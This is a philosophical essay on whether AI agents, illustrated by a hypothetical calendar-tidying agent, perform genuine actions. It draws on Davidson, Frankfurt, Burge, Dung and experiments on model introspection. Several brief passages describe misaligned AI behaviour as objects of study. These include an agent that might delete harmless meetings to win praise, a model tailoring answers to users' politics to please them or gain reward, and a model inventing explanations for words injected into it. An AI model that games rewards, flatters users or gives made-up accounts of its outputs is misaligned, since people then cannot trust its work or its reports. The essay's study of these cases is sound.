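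Keshet argues that drawing a token from a probability distribution isn't weighing alternatives or settling on one, even though getting different answers to the same prompt can look a little like the system choosing among options. He says the same of models that write reasoning text. Some systems generate several solutions to a problem and keep the most frequent one, but this only counts the solutions and doesn't compare them as reasons.

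That is a fair description of counting, but the calendar agent produces one line of reasoning, in which it may write that the client's meeting is the less urgent of the two, and then acts accordingly. To deny that this is weighing reasons, Keshet has to rely on the more general claim that all such text comes from learned statistical patterns. He points out that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for understanding.

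But what a process rewards is a poor guide to what it produces. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors only for leaving descendants, yet we have beliefs about things like train times. Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is also incomplete. It is true when a model learns to predict existing text, but when developers train a model by trial and error, the model samples its own outputs and training reinforces the successful ones.

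Much of what Keshet requires is also unnecessary for action, since small children act without being able to justify what they do. The calendar agent might likewise act without owning any commitments. Only the claim about intrinsic intentionality, if true, would show that the agent has no beliefs or desires and therefore cannot act.

We can examine that claim by comparing the agent with the thermometer. Suppose the agent writes to the wrong Lee, who replies that she has no meeting on Thursday. The agent then finds the right address and writes again. It needed only information to correct its error, whereas a thermometer that is five degrees out needs repair. An error that disappears when the evidence arrives looks more like a mistaken belief than a fault. Keshet could answer that only we, not the agent, regard the first email as an error, but he would then need to explain what regarding it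 as an error involves beyond noticing and correcting it.

### Goals from outside

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) define basic agency as a capacity for goal-directed action that responds to the environment. A bacterium has it because it keeps adjusting its movements to survive. They argue that current AI systems lack it and only imitate the pursuit of goals, since somebody specified their objectives in advance. They don't think that basic agency requires consciousness, and they allow that some future AI system could have it.

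A bacterium didn't choose to aim at survival, though. Natural selection gave it that aim, just as an engineer gives a system its objective. The bacterium dies if it fails, whereas nothing happens to the calendar agent if the calendar stays untidy. This difference would matter if goals had to serve whoever pursues them, but that is doubtful. A man who runs into a burning house to save a stranger is acting, even though his goal puts his own survival at risk.

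Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people formed by oppressive upbringings. They argue that training imposes values on a system that it can't critically revise. This may show that the system isn't autonomous, but not that it never acts. If a woman cooks dinner because her parents raised her to serve her husband, we may doubt that her values are her own, but she still cooks the dinner intentionally.

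The goal people supply is also often quite general. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, observe that people mostly set the final goals of today's AI agents, while the systems form their own plans and sub-goals. For example, the consultant asked for a tidy calendar, and the aim of getting rid of Thursday's meeting came from the agent.

A critic could add that a secretary adopts her employer's aims for reasons of her own, such as her wages or her pride in good work, whereas the calendar agent has no reason of its own to want a tidy calendar. Since it wants to clear Thursday only to keep the calendar tidy, the critic concludes that this wish isn't its own either. A defender could reply that the agent's trained tendency to do as users ask plays the same role as the secretary's pride. Training put that tendency there, but somebody may have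 instilled the secretary's pride too. If the defender is right, a goal can come from outside and still be the agent's, and the remaining question is whether the tendency amounts to wanting anything.

### Doing the work of a belief

According to functionalism, which Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor defended in the 1960s and 1970s, a state is a belief or a desire because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. Suppose the calendar agent is in a state that arises when it reads two overlapping entries, goes away if one of them moves, and leads it to write to a client if its task is to prevent clashes. On this view, that state is a belief about a clash because it does what such a belief would do.

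Keshet objects that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also require internal states that interact as beliefs and desires do. A table listing a reply to every possible message would lack such states, even if it matched a person's answers. Keshet adds that no functional organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning, but this denies functionalism without giving functionalists a reason to abandon it.

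A more useful question may be how much organisation a system needs. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* proposes describing agency as a profile with five dimensions instead of asking for a single yes or no. Dung does not discuss the calendar agent, but the agent's profile might look like this.

| Dimension | What raises it | The calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking a certain state and keeping at it when disturbed | Tries another address if an email bounces |
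| Autonomy | Starting without a prompt, and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | Waits for a request, but has learned most of what it uses |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without another's help | Sends the email, unless someone must approve it |
| Planning | Making decisions that depend on one another over time | Compares both meetings before writing to anyone |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | In dispute |

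Dung says that language models without additions lack efficacy because they only produce text. A mail tool changes that, but it does not by itself change whether the system acts for reasons, which is the dimension that matters for Davidson's theory. Dung sets a high standard for acting for reasons. He suggests that beliefs must represent things in a structured way, respond to evidence, and combine flexibly with one another and with different goals. A system that has such beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons, endorsing or revising them, is an intentional agent. Dung leaves open whether a system could qualify with less.

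The calendar case illustrates the requirement of flexible combination. Suppose the agent learns that the client is flying abroad on Wednesday night. This is a reason to drop the meeting if the agent's task is to clear the consultant's week, but a reason to bring it forward if the task is to close a deal with the client before he leaves. A system that uses the same information in both ways has something that works like a belief, while one that merely has separate routines for clearing weeks and closing deals does not.

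Dung thinks an account of agency should be neutral about origins, so that designers as well as natural selection could produce an agent. This directly answers the complaint that goals come from outside. But he defends this neutrality largely by arguing that an account which excluded AI from the start could not explain how AI systems differ. That is a good reason to adopt a broad concept of agency, though it won't persuade someone who thinks the narrower concept picks out what matters.

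Chai and Railton use an even broader concept of agency. They list seven capacities, including representing the environment, pursuing goals, expecting results and learning from feedback, and hold that together these enable a system to pursue a goal as circumstances change. Even a sponge larva that swims towards light and looks for a place to settle has some of these capacities, unlike a grain of sand in a current. A follower of Davidson could accept all this and still deny that the larva acts, since being an agent in Chai and Railton's sense doesn't require acting for a reason.

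Their remarks about language models are more relevant. They point out that a network's layers can hold higher-order patterns that work like categories, and that models use these patterns to answer "what if" questions, though so far only in a fairly shallow way. If that is right, calling a system "statistical" doesn't rule out the kind of structured representations Dung requires.

They also say that chatbots have no unified self and only simulate traits such as supportiveness. They argue that we can still regulate AI agents, because we already hold companies to norms even though companies have no unified psyche. The comparison is less helpful for showing that AI systems act, since a company can rely on the minds of its staff.

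### One belief or thousands

Davidson himself would probably have resisted the idea that a system could have just a few beliefs. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby illustrate his view with the example of intending to pour a cup of coffee. Nobody could have this intention without also believing that coffee is a liquid and that liquids can be poured, and these beliefs require others. On this view, a creature has either a large, mostly coherent network of beliefs and desires or none at all. Strasser and Wilby assume that current artificial systems would have none because they are inflexible.

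They reject this sharp division because children seem to acquire minds gradually. An infant can join in a game well before she has a full network of beliefs. Some artificial systems may similarly be more than tools but less than full agents.

Even if Davidson is right, his requirement is a stronger reason to deny that a thermostat acts than to deny that a language model does. The calendar agent can write sensibly about clients, apologies and what happens when two people expect to be in the same room. We can then check whether its behaviour is consistent with what it writes. If it doesn't flag a conflict when the same person has a meeting in London at noon and another in Leeds at half past, it is doubtful that it believes the entries are meetings that somebody has to attend. Enough such failures would be evidence that it has no beliefs about the calendar at all.

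### Beliefs as patterns

According to Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them is a good way of predicting and explaining its behaviour, and we don't need to find a particular inner state. Dung adopts this standard for goals. A chess program meets it because we can predict its next move by assuming that it is trying to capture the queen, when a list of its instructions would be too long to use. A pocket calculator doesn't, since saying that it wants the right answer adds nothing to what we can predict.

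Keshet replies that we can't infer what is really there from the usefulness of a way of talking. But on Dung's reading, when it is useful to attribute goals, that is because the behaviour has a pattern that exists whether or not anyone notices it. Suppose the calendar agent checks for clashes, tries a second address and stops when the week is in order. We could predict all of this by assuming that it is trying to tidy the calendar. We could also predict it from a complete record of the network's arithmetic, but someone with only that record could easily miss what these steps have in common.

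A harder problem is that more than one goal may fit the pattern. Dung says that we can best predict a sufficiently complex foundation model (a model trained on broad data and not yet adapted to a task) by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. If this were also the calendar agent's only goal, its tool call would be intentional under the description "writing likely text" but not under the description "cancelling a meeting". The agent would have cancelled the meeting unintentionally, just as the man at the switch unintentionally alerted the prowler.

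Either goal would make the call an action, since an action need only be intentional under some description. But a client who asks why the agent cancelled on him would get a very different answer depending on the goal. The goal of tidying probably fits this agent better, because developers have trained it further to complete tasks and because it tries again when an email bounces. The goal of predicting text accurately would give it no obvious reason to resend the email.

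Strasser and Wilby raise another doubt about interpretationism. They say we can attribute beliefs to a person in almost any situation, but to a machine only within the domain it was designed for. They therefore propose an "AI-stance" between treating something as a designed object and treating it as a full believer. A language model's domain is much wider than a chess program's, so its limit is harder to find. Where attributing beliefs does stop working, an interpretationist should say that the system has no beliefs there, but it may still have some about the calendar.

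### Probabilities and reasons

According to Keshet, we can fully describe a language model's operation as a mapping from inputs to probabilities. Does this leave no room for reasons? Suppose that over many runs the calendar agent behaves like this:

P(cancel | clash on Thursday) = 0.7

P(cancel | no clash) = 0.01

These probabilities are roughly what we would expect if the clash were the agent's reason for cancelling. The probabilistic description and the description in terms of reasons are compatible but not equivalent, because smoke affects the probability that a smoke alarm rings in a similar way, and nobody thinks that smoke is the alarm's reason for ringing.

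The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* explains that Davidson thought reasons cause actions, but that no strict laws connect mental events, described as mental, with each other or with physical events. He reconciled these claims by holding that every mental event is also a physical event. A man's decision to flip a switch, for example, is an event in his brain, and a strict law may cover that event when we describe it in physical terms. If a complete physical description of an event meant that no reason was involved, nobody would ever have acted for a reason.

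Davidson denies that there are strict laws of the mental, but this does not rule out AI systems having minds, even though we can calculate the probability of every token exactly from the input and the network. That calculation relates lists of numbers to tokens. It involves no beliefs or cancellations, and there is no exact rule for getting from the numbers to "it believes there is a clash". Davidson would expect an exact law at the level of arithmetic for any physical system, whether or not it had a mind.

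So a probabilistic description leaves the question open. Researchers can learn more by testing experimentally whether information about the clash combines with different goals, and whether the agent settles on cancelling before it writes the call.

### The draw

Random sampling seems to be a separate threat. If the word "cancel" came up by chance, how can the cancellation be the system's own?

Keshet plausibly says that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism and that randomness can't make anyone the author of anything. But if adding chance can't make an output the system's own, then removing it can't either. It would be very strange if the calendar agent acquired intentions when an operator set it to always choose the most likely token, and lost them when she switched it back.

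Chance also plays a part in ordinary actions. Davidson points out that a want is never directed at one exact action. Someone who wants the light on would be satisfied by any of countless movements at slightly different moments. A woman who takes one of twelve identical tins of soup from a shelf has a reason to take a tin but not that particular one, yet taking it is still her action. Similarly, it hardly matters if the draw determines whether the agent writes "unfortunately" or "I'm afraid".

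The draw between "cancel" and "move" is more serious. If the agent's only aim is to end the clash, either word will do. That aim explains why the agent did one or the other, but not why it cancelled the meeting instead of moving it. The client can't learn why his appointment was cancelled rather than moved, because the agent had no reason to prefer cancelling.

Suppose the reasoning text had also noted that the consultant had already put this client off twice, so that moving the meeting was clearly better than cancelling it. Drawing "cancel" would then go against the agent's own assessment. It could still be an action, since people also act against their better judgement, and Davidson allows that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best. There would still be a reason to cancel, because it would end the clash.

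An agent might, however, delete a birthday reminder because of a very unlikely random draw, when none of its aims favour doing so. The deletion is then not intentional under any description, so on Davidson's theory it is an event but not an action. Dung makes a similar point with a robot that chooses all its movements at random. The robot may start moving by itself and affect its surroundings, but it isn't an agent, because it has no goals. So whether an output is the system's own depends on whether the system's aims explain why the options were likely, not on whether a random draw chose between them.

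The timing of the draw also matters. In the calendar case, it happens in the reasoning text, and the finished plan then makes the tool call very likely, so chance affects which plan the agent forms more than whether it carries the plan out. If the agent draws "cancel" and only then writes that the meeting wasn't urgent, that sentence can help cause the call, but it came too late to be the reason for choosing to cancel.

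### The premise in dispute

People who disagree about the calendar agent can still agree that the overlapping entries led to the tool call, that the agent would have written to someone else if the clash had been with someone else, and that the network computed probabilities throughout. They can also accept Davidson's claim that nothing is an action without the right mental causes. They disagree about the premise that the agent has no beliefs, pro attitudes or intentions of its own, because they disagree about the more general question of whether a state that functions as a belief or goal in a system is a belief or goal of that system.

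Functionalists accept this claim, and interpretationists accept a version of it but look for the pattern in behaviour. Keshet rejects it because a state could play that whole role and still mean nothing to the system. Formosa and colleagues reject it when other people have fixed the system's goals. These objections are independent. If engineers built a calendar agent that formed and revised its own final goals, Formosa and colleagues would have much less reason to deny that it acts, but Keshet could still say that those goals meant nothing to it.

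## The view that control is enough for action

When a spider walks across a table, it moves its own legs, unlike when a draught blows it across. Few of us would say that a spider has intentions, yet walking still seems to be something it does. If it is, the causal theory of action is too strict, and the calendar agent might act even if it has no beliefs, desires or intentions.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the spider as an example in "The Problem of Action" (1978), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it as a case of low-level active doing. According to the teaching slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, Frankfurt held that the contrast between actions and mere happenings is the same in spiders as in people. If so, the contrast must rest on something that spiders and people share. Pacherie (2026) similarly complains in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human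 intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about simpler kinds of action.

### The coasting driver

Frankfurt looks at what is going on during a movement, not at what came before it. Suppose a driver lets his car coast downhill and doesn't intervene because he is happy with its speed and direction. Frankfurt thinks the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver is prepared to intervene and could do so fairly effectively. On this account, a bodily movement is an action if the agent guides it in the same sense, so that she would correct it if something pushed it off course, even if nothing ever does.

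Guidance has to be a readiness rather than a further activity. As Di Nucci (2013) points out in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, explaining action by control, and control by something the agent does, would be circular.

The account explains why Davidson's climber doesn't act when the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that his hands open. He has lost control of his hands, so he isn't guiding them. Di Nucci thinks a lack of control is what bothers us in all such cases, including the one with the wild pigs, where nobody controls the herd. He admits that this doesn't prove that a theory of action needs a condition about control, since causal theorists may find another way to explain our reaction. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, for example, require that a plan contained in the agent's intention guide the action. Di Nucci denies that having the right mental causes is what makes a movement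 an action, though he doesn't deny that people have intentions or that intentions play some causal role.

Someone who agrees with him does not have to decide whether the calendar agent believes or intends anything before rejecting the argument that its tool calls are not actions.

Not every correction is guidance by the agent, though. A person's pupils widen when the light fades and narrow when it returns, but she doesn't guide them. Frankfurt therefore requires that we can identify the correcting mechanism with the agent. The slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* list two problems for his view: what guidance is, and when we can attribute it to an agent. Both arise for AI systems. If the mail server times out and the harness automatically tries again, the harness has corrected for a disturbance, but in much the same way that pupils adjust to light.

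### Guiding a tool call

Suppose the sampling step draws the wrong surname at the twelfth of a tool call's 30 tokens. The model takes that surname as input when it computes the next token. It can't delete the name, but it might leave the call unfinished so that the harness rejects it, and then start again. If it would do this, it has some guidance over the call while writing it, but it has very little if it would carry on as though the name were right. Experiments are needed to find out which of these models do.

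Once the mail program has run, the agent can no longer affect the email. It guided at most the writing of the call, and the email's arrival is a consequence. But engineers could build the harness to hold each email for ten minutes, show the model any new messages every minute, and let it withdraw the email. If nothing relevant arrived, the agent would let the email go out. Like the coasting driver, it would then be guiding the sending itself.

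The consultant might be in that position too. Suppose she watches the countdown with her pointer over a "stop" button and decides that the email is fine. On Frankfurt's account, the sending seems to be under her guidance even though she only watches, because she is ready and able to intervene. It is not under her guidance if she is at lunch during the countdown.

But the calendar agent and the consultant now both guide the email, much as a learner and an instructor ready to brake both guide a car with dual controls. We would normally say that the learner is driving. One could exclude the instructor by requiring an agent to produce the movement as well as guide it, but this would also exclude the coasting driver, whose car moves because of gravity. Perhaps two agents can guide the same thing at once. If so, the calendar agent's guidance can show that it acted, but not that the consultant didn't.

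### The whole animal

Tyler Burge (2009) has a different view of whose control counts. In his account of "primitive agency", action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, and it has to come from the individual's "central behavioral capacities", not purely from its sub-systems. He starts from examples such as swimming, eating, hunting and looking after young, and he thinks that even some single-celled organisms act.

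Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, explains that Burge counts behaviour as action only if it comes from the animal's central capacities. A muscle twitch or a tiny jump of the eye isn't the animal's behaviour, because it belongs only to a part of the animal. Shivering, sneezing and a deer's freezing in the headlights belong to the whole animal, but they are passive.

Burge's division fits the calendar agent quite well, though he wasn't writing about software. The random draw of one token belongs to the sampling step, as the jump belongs to the eye. Breaking off mid-sentence at a length limit is more like shivering, even though we say that the agent stopped. The best candidate for behaviour of the whole agent is a tool call that combines information about the clash on Thursday, the client's address and the consultant's request.

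Pollon objects that nothing could show Burge to be wrong. Burge doesn't define "central", and says his description is a guide, not a definition. Pollon argues that one can read it so loosely that anything that moves is an agent, or so strictly that only creatures with beliefs and desires are, which is the restriction Burge set out to avoid. A language model makes this problem worse because it has no obvious centre. Someone who wanted to count the tool call as an action could call the network the centre and the harness the periphery, while an opponent could describe the network as a stack of layers with nothing in charge.

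Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. The water flea *Daphnia* uses several senses to move towards the place that best balances its needs, which often compete. Pollon takes such movement to be the basic biological kind of agency. A calendar agent also makes trade-offs when it weighs a client's patience against the consultant's free time. But it doesn't change its location, and Pollon relies on change of location to distinguish action from other behaviour. This restriction is sensible for a theory about organisms, but it would be a strange reason to deny that a system without a location acts.

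### Two questions about an unfamiliar system

Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), separates the question of whether a system is an agent from the question of whether a given piece of its behaviour is an action or merely something that happens to it. Philosophers of action tend to treat these as one question. They have mostly discussed the second because they had in mind healthy adult humans, whose agency nobody doubted.

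Wong thinks that with AI systems, we have to decide whether a system is an agent before we can decide which of its outputs are actions. We could easily distinguish an output that a system produced by learning from one that a faulty circuit caused, but that wouldn't show that the system was active in producing the first. If Wong is right, we can't infer that a system is an agent by identifying one of its tool calls as a basic action. However, Wong grants that to decide whether something is an agent, we need some idea of which parts of its normal behaviour could be actions. In practice, then, we would have to work on both questions together.

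We can identify agents by examining a system's internal structure or by observing what it does. Wong counts most theories of action as structural, including Davidson's, which identifies agents by their capacity to act for reasons, and Burge's, which identifies them by central control. The objection to structural theories is that they favour familiar structures, because their proponents study how people or animals work and then tend to treat what they find as a requirement for agency. Before excluding a system that works differently, we would need a reason to think that its structure couldn't support agency.

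Tests of behaviour have the opposite fault. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed that people readily attribute agency to geometric shapes moving on a screen. Dennett's approach partly guards against this because it requires attributions to pick out a real pattern. Wong's deeper worry is that we would take the attribution back if we opened up a system that had passed every such test and found nothing inside that could plausibly support agency.

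Wong concluded that we need both kinds of evidence, and applied this to ChatGPT. In one study, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual humans to be human 67% of the time. Wong still thought doubt was reasonable, partly because language models did badly on puzzles that test abstract reasoning, such as those in ARC. ChatGPT's general abilities apparently didn't rest on more specific ones, as people's do.

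That part of the case is now dated. Models improved so quickly that ARC's makers had to release harder versions, as Barandiaran and Almendros note in a revised version of *Transforming Agency* (2024). Better scores don't remove Wong's other reason for doubt, which is that we don't understand how training produces the abilities we see in these systems.

### Goals from rewards

The structural evidence that Wong finds most favourable comes from Butlin's "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to produce outputs according to how useful they are for getting reward. According to Wong, Butlin argues that such a system has goals of its own in some sense and so counts as an agent.

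Suppose developers train the calendar agent on thousands of practice calendars and give it a point whenever no clash remains. In some runs an email bounces and the agent tries a second address. Those runs score better, so training makes second attempts more likely. The trained agent then tries again because doing so raised its score in training. A model that had only learned to predict text might also try again, but because people in its training text did.

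But a moth may be brown because brown moths survived, and no moth is brown in order to achieve anything. Training could similarly leave a system with useful habits and no goals. Even if the rewards did instil a goal, it is unclear which one. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, which might give a system the goal of being helpful or only of pleasing its raters.

### If the action did something else

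MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, propose a test that bears on both problems. They ask whether a system would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects, and they treat this adaptability as the most important feature of a goal-directed agent. For example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If someone replaced his lawn with grass that needs no water, he would probably stop, but a timer would keep watering.

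The change must be one that the agent can take into account when deciding how to behave. If Mr Jones has already turned on the tap when somebody paints the lawn green, his failure to adapt is not evidence about his goals.

To test the calendar agent, we might have it delete a meeting and make sure the client receives exactly one notice. In office A, deleting a meeting changes only the consultant's own calendar, so the client needs an email as well. In office B, the calendar program notifies everyone whenever somebody deletes a meeting, and this is in the tool description. We compare the agent with a simple script that always deletes the meeting and then sends an email. The figures are invented.

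| | Sends an email in A | Sends an email in B | Success in A | Success in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar agent | 96% | 5% | 96% | 95% |
| Script | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If we looked only at office A, we would probably prefer the script. The difference appears when we change what deleting a meeting does. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring how well a system adapts by its worst-case regret, which is the largest gap between the best possible result and the result it gets. With perfect success counted as 1, this gives

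agent: max(1 − 0.96, 1 − 0.95) = 0.05

script: max(1 − 1, 1 − 0) = 1

The same method helps to identify the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention a language model that adapts its answers to each user's political leanings, which suggests that it aims to please or to get more reward. We could tell the calendar agent that the consultant praises any calendar with few entries, even if they clash. If the agent starts deleting harmless meetings, its goal was probably not tidiness.

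This is a test of behaviour in which the experimenter has to change something as well as watch. Heider and Simmel's shapes would fail it, since they would follow the same path whatever their movements brought about. MacDermott and colleagues also announce a result that adaptation requires a system to have a causal model of its environment, which would connect the two kinds of evidence that Wong wants. They say only that an agent acts *as if* it had preferences. A follower of Davidson could therefore accept every result of the test and still ask whether the preferences are real, though the view that control is enough doesn't require them to be.

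### Adapting in training and adapting on the job

MacDermott and colleagues count both a cold person putting on a coat and a species growing thicker fur over many generations as adaptation, and distinguish them by speed. They put language models at the highest of four levels because the models learn from people, both in training and from what a user tells them. But these two kinds of learning are very different for our purposes, since in training the developers' procedure changes the network, and the calendar agent hasn't yet begun its work for the consultant.

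Suppose office B's tool description doesn't mention the automatic notice. The agent sends its own email, and the client replies that he has received two notices. If the agent then stops sending extra emails for the rest of the week's tidying, it has adapted during the task, but if it keeps sending them until the developers retrain it, the adaptation happened through retraining. The retrained model might even keep omitting the email after a move back to office A, in which case it would only have replaced one habit with another.

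If we swapped a thermostat's wires so that "on" switched the boiler off, it would keep signalling "on" while the house froze. The manufacturer would notice the complaints and redesign it, so the thermostat passes the test only when considered together with its manufacturer. MacDermott and colleagues accept that agency depends on which variables one includes in the model. It follows that if a system adapts only in training, we have no reason to locate control in the deployed system. We do have a reason if it adapts during the task, which is also much closer to what Frankfurt meant by guidance.

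### Something to lose

For some philosophers, adapting isn't enough either. A candle flame draws in air and wax and keeps itself going for hours, but nobody thinks it acts. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, compares the flame with a bacterium swimming towards sugar and sets out three conditions for agency from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. An agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. In their definition, the norms come from what the system needs to keep existing.

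Barandiaran and Almendros apply these conditions to language models. A model isn't an individual in the required sense, because its own activity didn't produce it and doesn't even directly affect it. It generates no norms or goals of its own. It is only partly the source of its activity, since it neither starts its exchanges with the world nor keeps them going. They call it a "library-that-talks", but they think such systems can change human agency more deeply than earlier tools did.

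Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models lack *autonomous* agency, and Wong's distinction helps to show what that conclusion covers. A sheepdog working to a shepherd's whistle doesn't set the aim of the work or decide when it starts, yet its running is its own action. So a particular action needn't meet the second and third conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that the dog was already an agent, with needs of its own, before anyone whistled. The calendar agent has no such needs outside its work. This difference matters only if an action has to come from something that is an agent in other respects too.

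### Having a past

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a threshold that humans and higher animals meet but that doesn't require life or consciousness. They start from the idea that some things are up to an agent. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What is up to an agent depends on three things: its environment, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual. The agent's actions in turn change all three.

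On this view, single-celled organisms are not agents, because their reaction to light depends on their kind, not on anything that has happened to them. Burge would disagree, and Frankfurt might too, since a spider could guide its legs without having learned anything.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judge that the language models of their time were not yet agents. One sign of this, they think, is that the models give answers unrelated to the question. This is weak evidence, since a confused person may do the same. But they also point to a remedy, which is to combine an existing design for simulated characters that remember and plan with modules like Coscientist, a system that plans and carries out chemistry experiments.

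Many AI agents now have some of what van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require. Suppose the calendar agent keeps a file of notes. After an email bounces, it notes that Lee has changed address, and the following week it reads the note and gets the address right. It may also save a short program for finding clashes, which adds to its repertoire. Another consultant's agent runs on the same network but has different notes, so it behaves differently. Each agent's own history affects what it does next. This is a large step towards meeting the requirements, even though the network itself stays the same.

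Performance on longer tasks is also evidence that AI systems can keep to an aim. MacDermott and colleagues remarked that language agents such as AutoGPT soon strayed from their task. But METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that newer models can complete tasks that take a skilled person much longer than the tasks that earlier models could complete. Although this measures how much work a task involves, not how long the system runs, a system that constantly lost track of its aim couldn't do so well.

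Barandiaran and Almendros have less reason to change their minds. An agent that works for days and sets its own reminders comes closer to being a sustained source of its activity, and one that reads its own notes is affected by what it has done. But the notes don't keep it in existence; if it fills the file with nonsense, it will work badly, but it won't run out of anything it needs. The consultant also still supplies the goal. Memory therefore does much more to meet a requirement about history than one about survival.

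### Where the controlling system ends

The notes also make it harder to say what the agent is. The network serves many customers and a single run ends on Friday, so the notes belong to neither. Burge's "whole individual" is easy to identify in a spider, but for an AI agent there are several candidates, and the basic action is different for each.

| What we count as the system | Its basic action, if it acts | What other parts do |
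|---|---|---|
| The model alone | At most, computing probabilities | The sampling step chooses the tokens |
| One run: the model, the sampling step and the text so far | Writing the tool call | The harness sends the email |
| The model and harness together, with the notes | Sending the email | Nothing outside is needed until the mail program has run |

The model alone is a poor candidate for agency on any account of control, because it gets no feedback for making corrections while it computes one set of probabilities. A run is the smallest system that could guide anything, since each token it produces becomes part of its next input and so provides that feedback.

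There is also a good case that the larger system of model and harness controls the behaviour. The same model can succeed at a task in one harness and fail at it in another, so it would be odd to leave the harness out when explaining what controlled the success. But glasses also make a great difference to what some people can do, and we don't count them as part of the person.

Burge's account lets us count the harness as part of the agent without counting everything it does as action. When the harness sends an email because the model wrote a tool call, the sending comes from the system's central capacities, if it has any, and the harness can be part of what acts. An automatic retry after a timeout comes from a sub-system, so it can be something like a reflex.

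The choice of what counts as the system matters most when the model and the harness conflict. Suppose the model writes a call to send a rude email and a filter in the harness blocks it. If the system is the run, it tried to send the email and something else stopped it. If the system includes the harness, it started to send the email and stopped itself, as a person might hold back a rude remark.

Tomczyk would draw the boundary wider still. She argues that a human and a device can together form one autonomous agent, which meets the conditions of agency because part of it is alive. If the consultant and her calendar software formed such an agent, her request and the tool call would both be steps within it, and the two together would send the email. This is more plausible if she works with the software all day, correcting and redirecting it, than if she types one sentence and leaves.

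The boundary can also move during a task. Suppose the company replaces the model overnight, halfway through a week's tidying, and the new model continues from the old one's notes. If the agent is the model, one agent deleted Thursday's meeting and another wrote to the client. If the agent is the harness and notes together with whatever model is running, the same agent did both.

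## Experiments on whether an output is the system's own doing

If someone grabs your wrist and a glass falls from your hand, you usually know at once that you didn't drop it, because you weren't about to let go. Researchers can look for a similar mismatch between what a language model was about to do and what happened. This is easier in one respect than psychologists' work with people, because researchers can read a model's internal states and change them while it works.

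If an output is the model's own doing, we would expect the model to have planned it, at least roughly, before writing it, and changing the plan to change the text. We would also expect the model to respond differently to its own words than to words that somebody forced on it. "Plan" here means only a state that forms before the text and affects what the model writes. Functionalists and Keshet disagree about whether such a state amounts to an intention.

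### Words put in a model's mouth

Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used this technique on Claude models made by Anthropic, Lindsey's employer. A model read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and had to say which word came to mind. Lindsey filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models typically called it an accident.

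This alone shows little, because anyone reading the conversation could tell that "bread" was an odd answer. So Lindsey also altered the models' internal states, each of which is a long list of numbers. Lindsey recorded these numbers when a model was about to talk about bread, and subtracted the average of the numbers recorded when it was about to talk about other things. The difference was a pattern representing bread. Lindsey added this pattern at different points in the conversation, without changing the text.

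| Pattern added | When | Does the model call "bread" an accident? |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Typically |
| Bread | While it reads the sentence | Less often |
| Another random word | While it reads the sentence | More often than with the bread pattern |
| Bread | While it reads the question about what it meant | No similar drop |

When the model accepted the word, it sometimes made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. The drop was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of the nine publicly released models in the study, though many of the others showed it too. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) first reported these results, so they don't cover later models.

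The test used 50 random pairs of sentence and word. To compare models, Lindsey used the network layer and pattern strength that worked best for each one, which probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. Replies were at most 20 tokens long, and a model that claimed the word and then backed away still counted as accepting it, so the experiment measures a first reaction rather than a considered view.

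The bread pattern did not work as well when Lindsey added it during the question, so the model's answer depends partly on its states before the word appeared, not just on what was active when it answered. This supports the view that models have something that works like an intention. It is also a problem for Keshet's claim that a model has no standpoint from which to endorse or disown its outputs, although Keshet could reply that "that was an accident" is one more sampled output with no commitment behind it. The result does not affect the view that people act through the system, since a press officer can know which words she meant to say and still speak for the company.

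### Fitting the plan and writing the word

The model detects when a word fits poorly with its own earlier states, but it does not detect who wrote the word. If it had been about to say "picture" and Lindsey had filled in "picture", the network would have computed exactly what it would have computed if the sampling step had drawn the word, so it could not have told the two cases apart. The model would presumably also make the opposite mistake, disowning a word that nobody had forced on it, if the sampling step happened to draw a very unlikely word such as "bread".

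I don't think this makes the test useless. On Davidson's theory, a model would be right to disown a word that came from an unlikely random draw, since none of its aims explain the word. People can make the same sort of mistake. If someone nudged your hand exactly as you were about to move it, you might well think you had done it all yourself.

A more serious doubt is whether the bread pattern gives the model a plan to say "bread" or only makes the sentence seem to be about bread. Lindsey checked how well the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure the pattern hadn't overwritten the text. But that check doesn't separate the two possibilities, because in a game where you say whatever comes to mind, having bread in mind and being about to say "bread" are nearly the same thing. Asking for the opposite of the word that comes to mind would help. If a pattern for "hot" then made the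 model accept "cold" as intended and reject "hot", its answers would depend on something more like a plan.

### How much models notice

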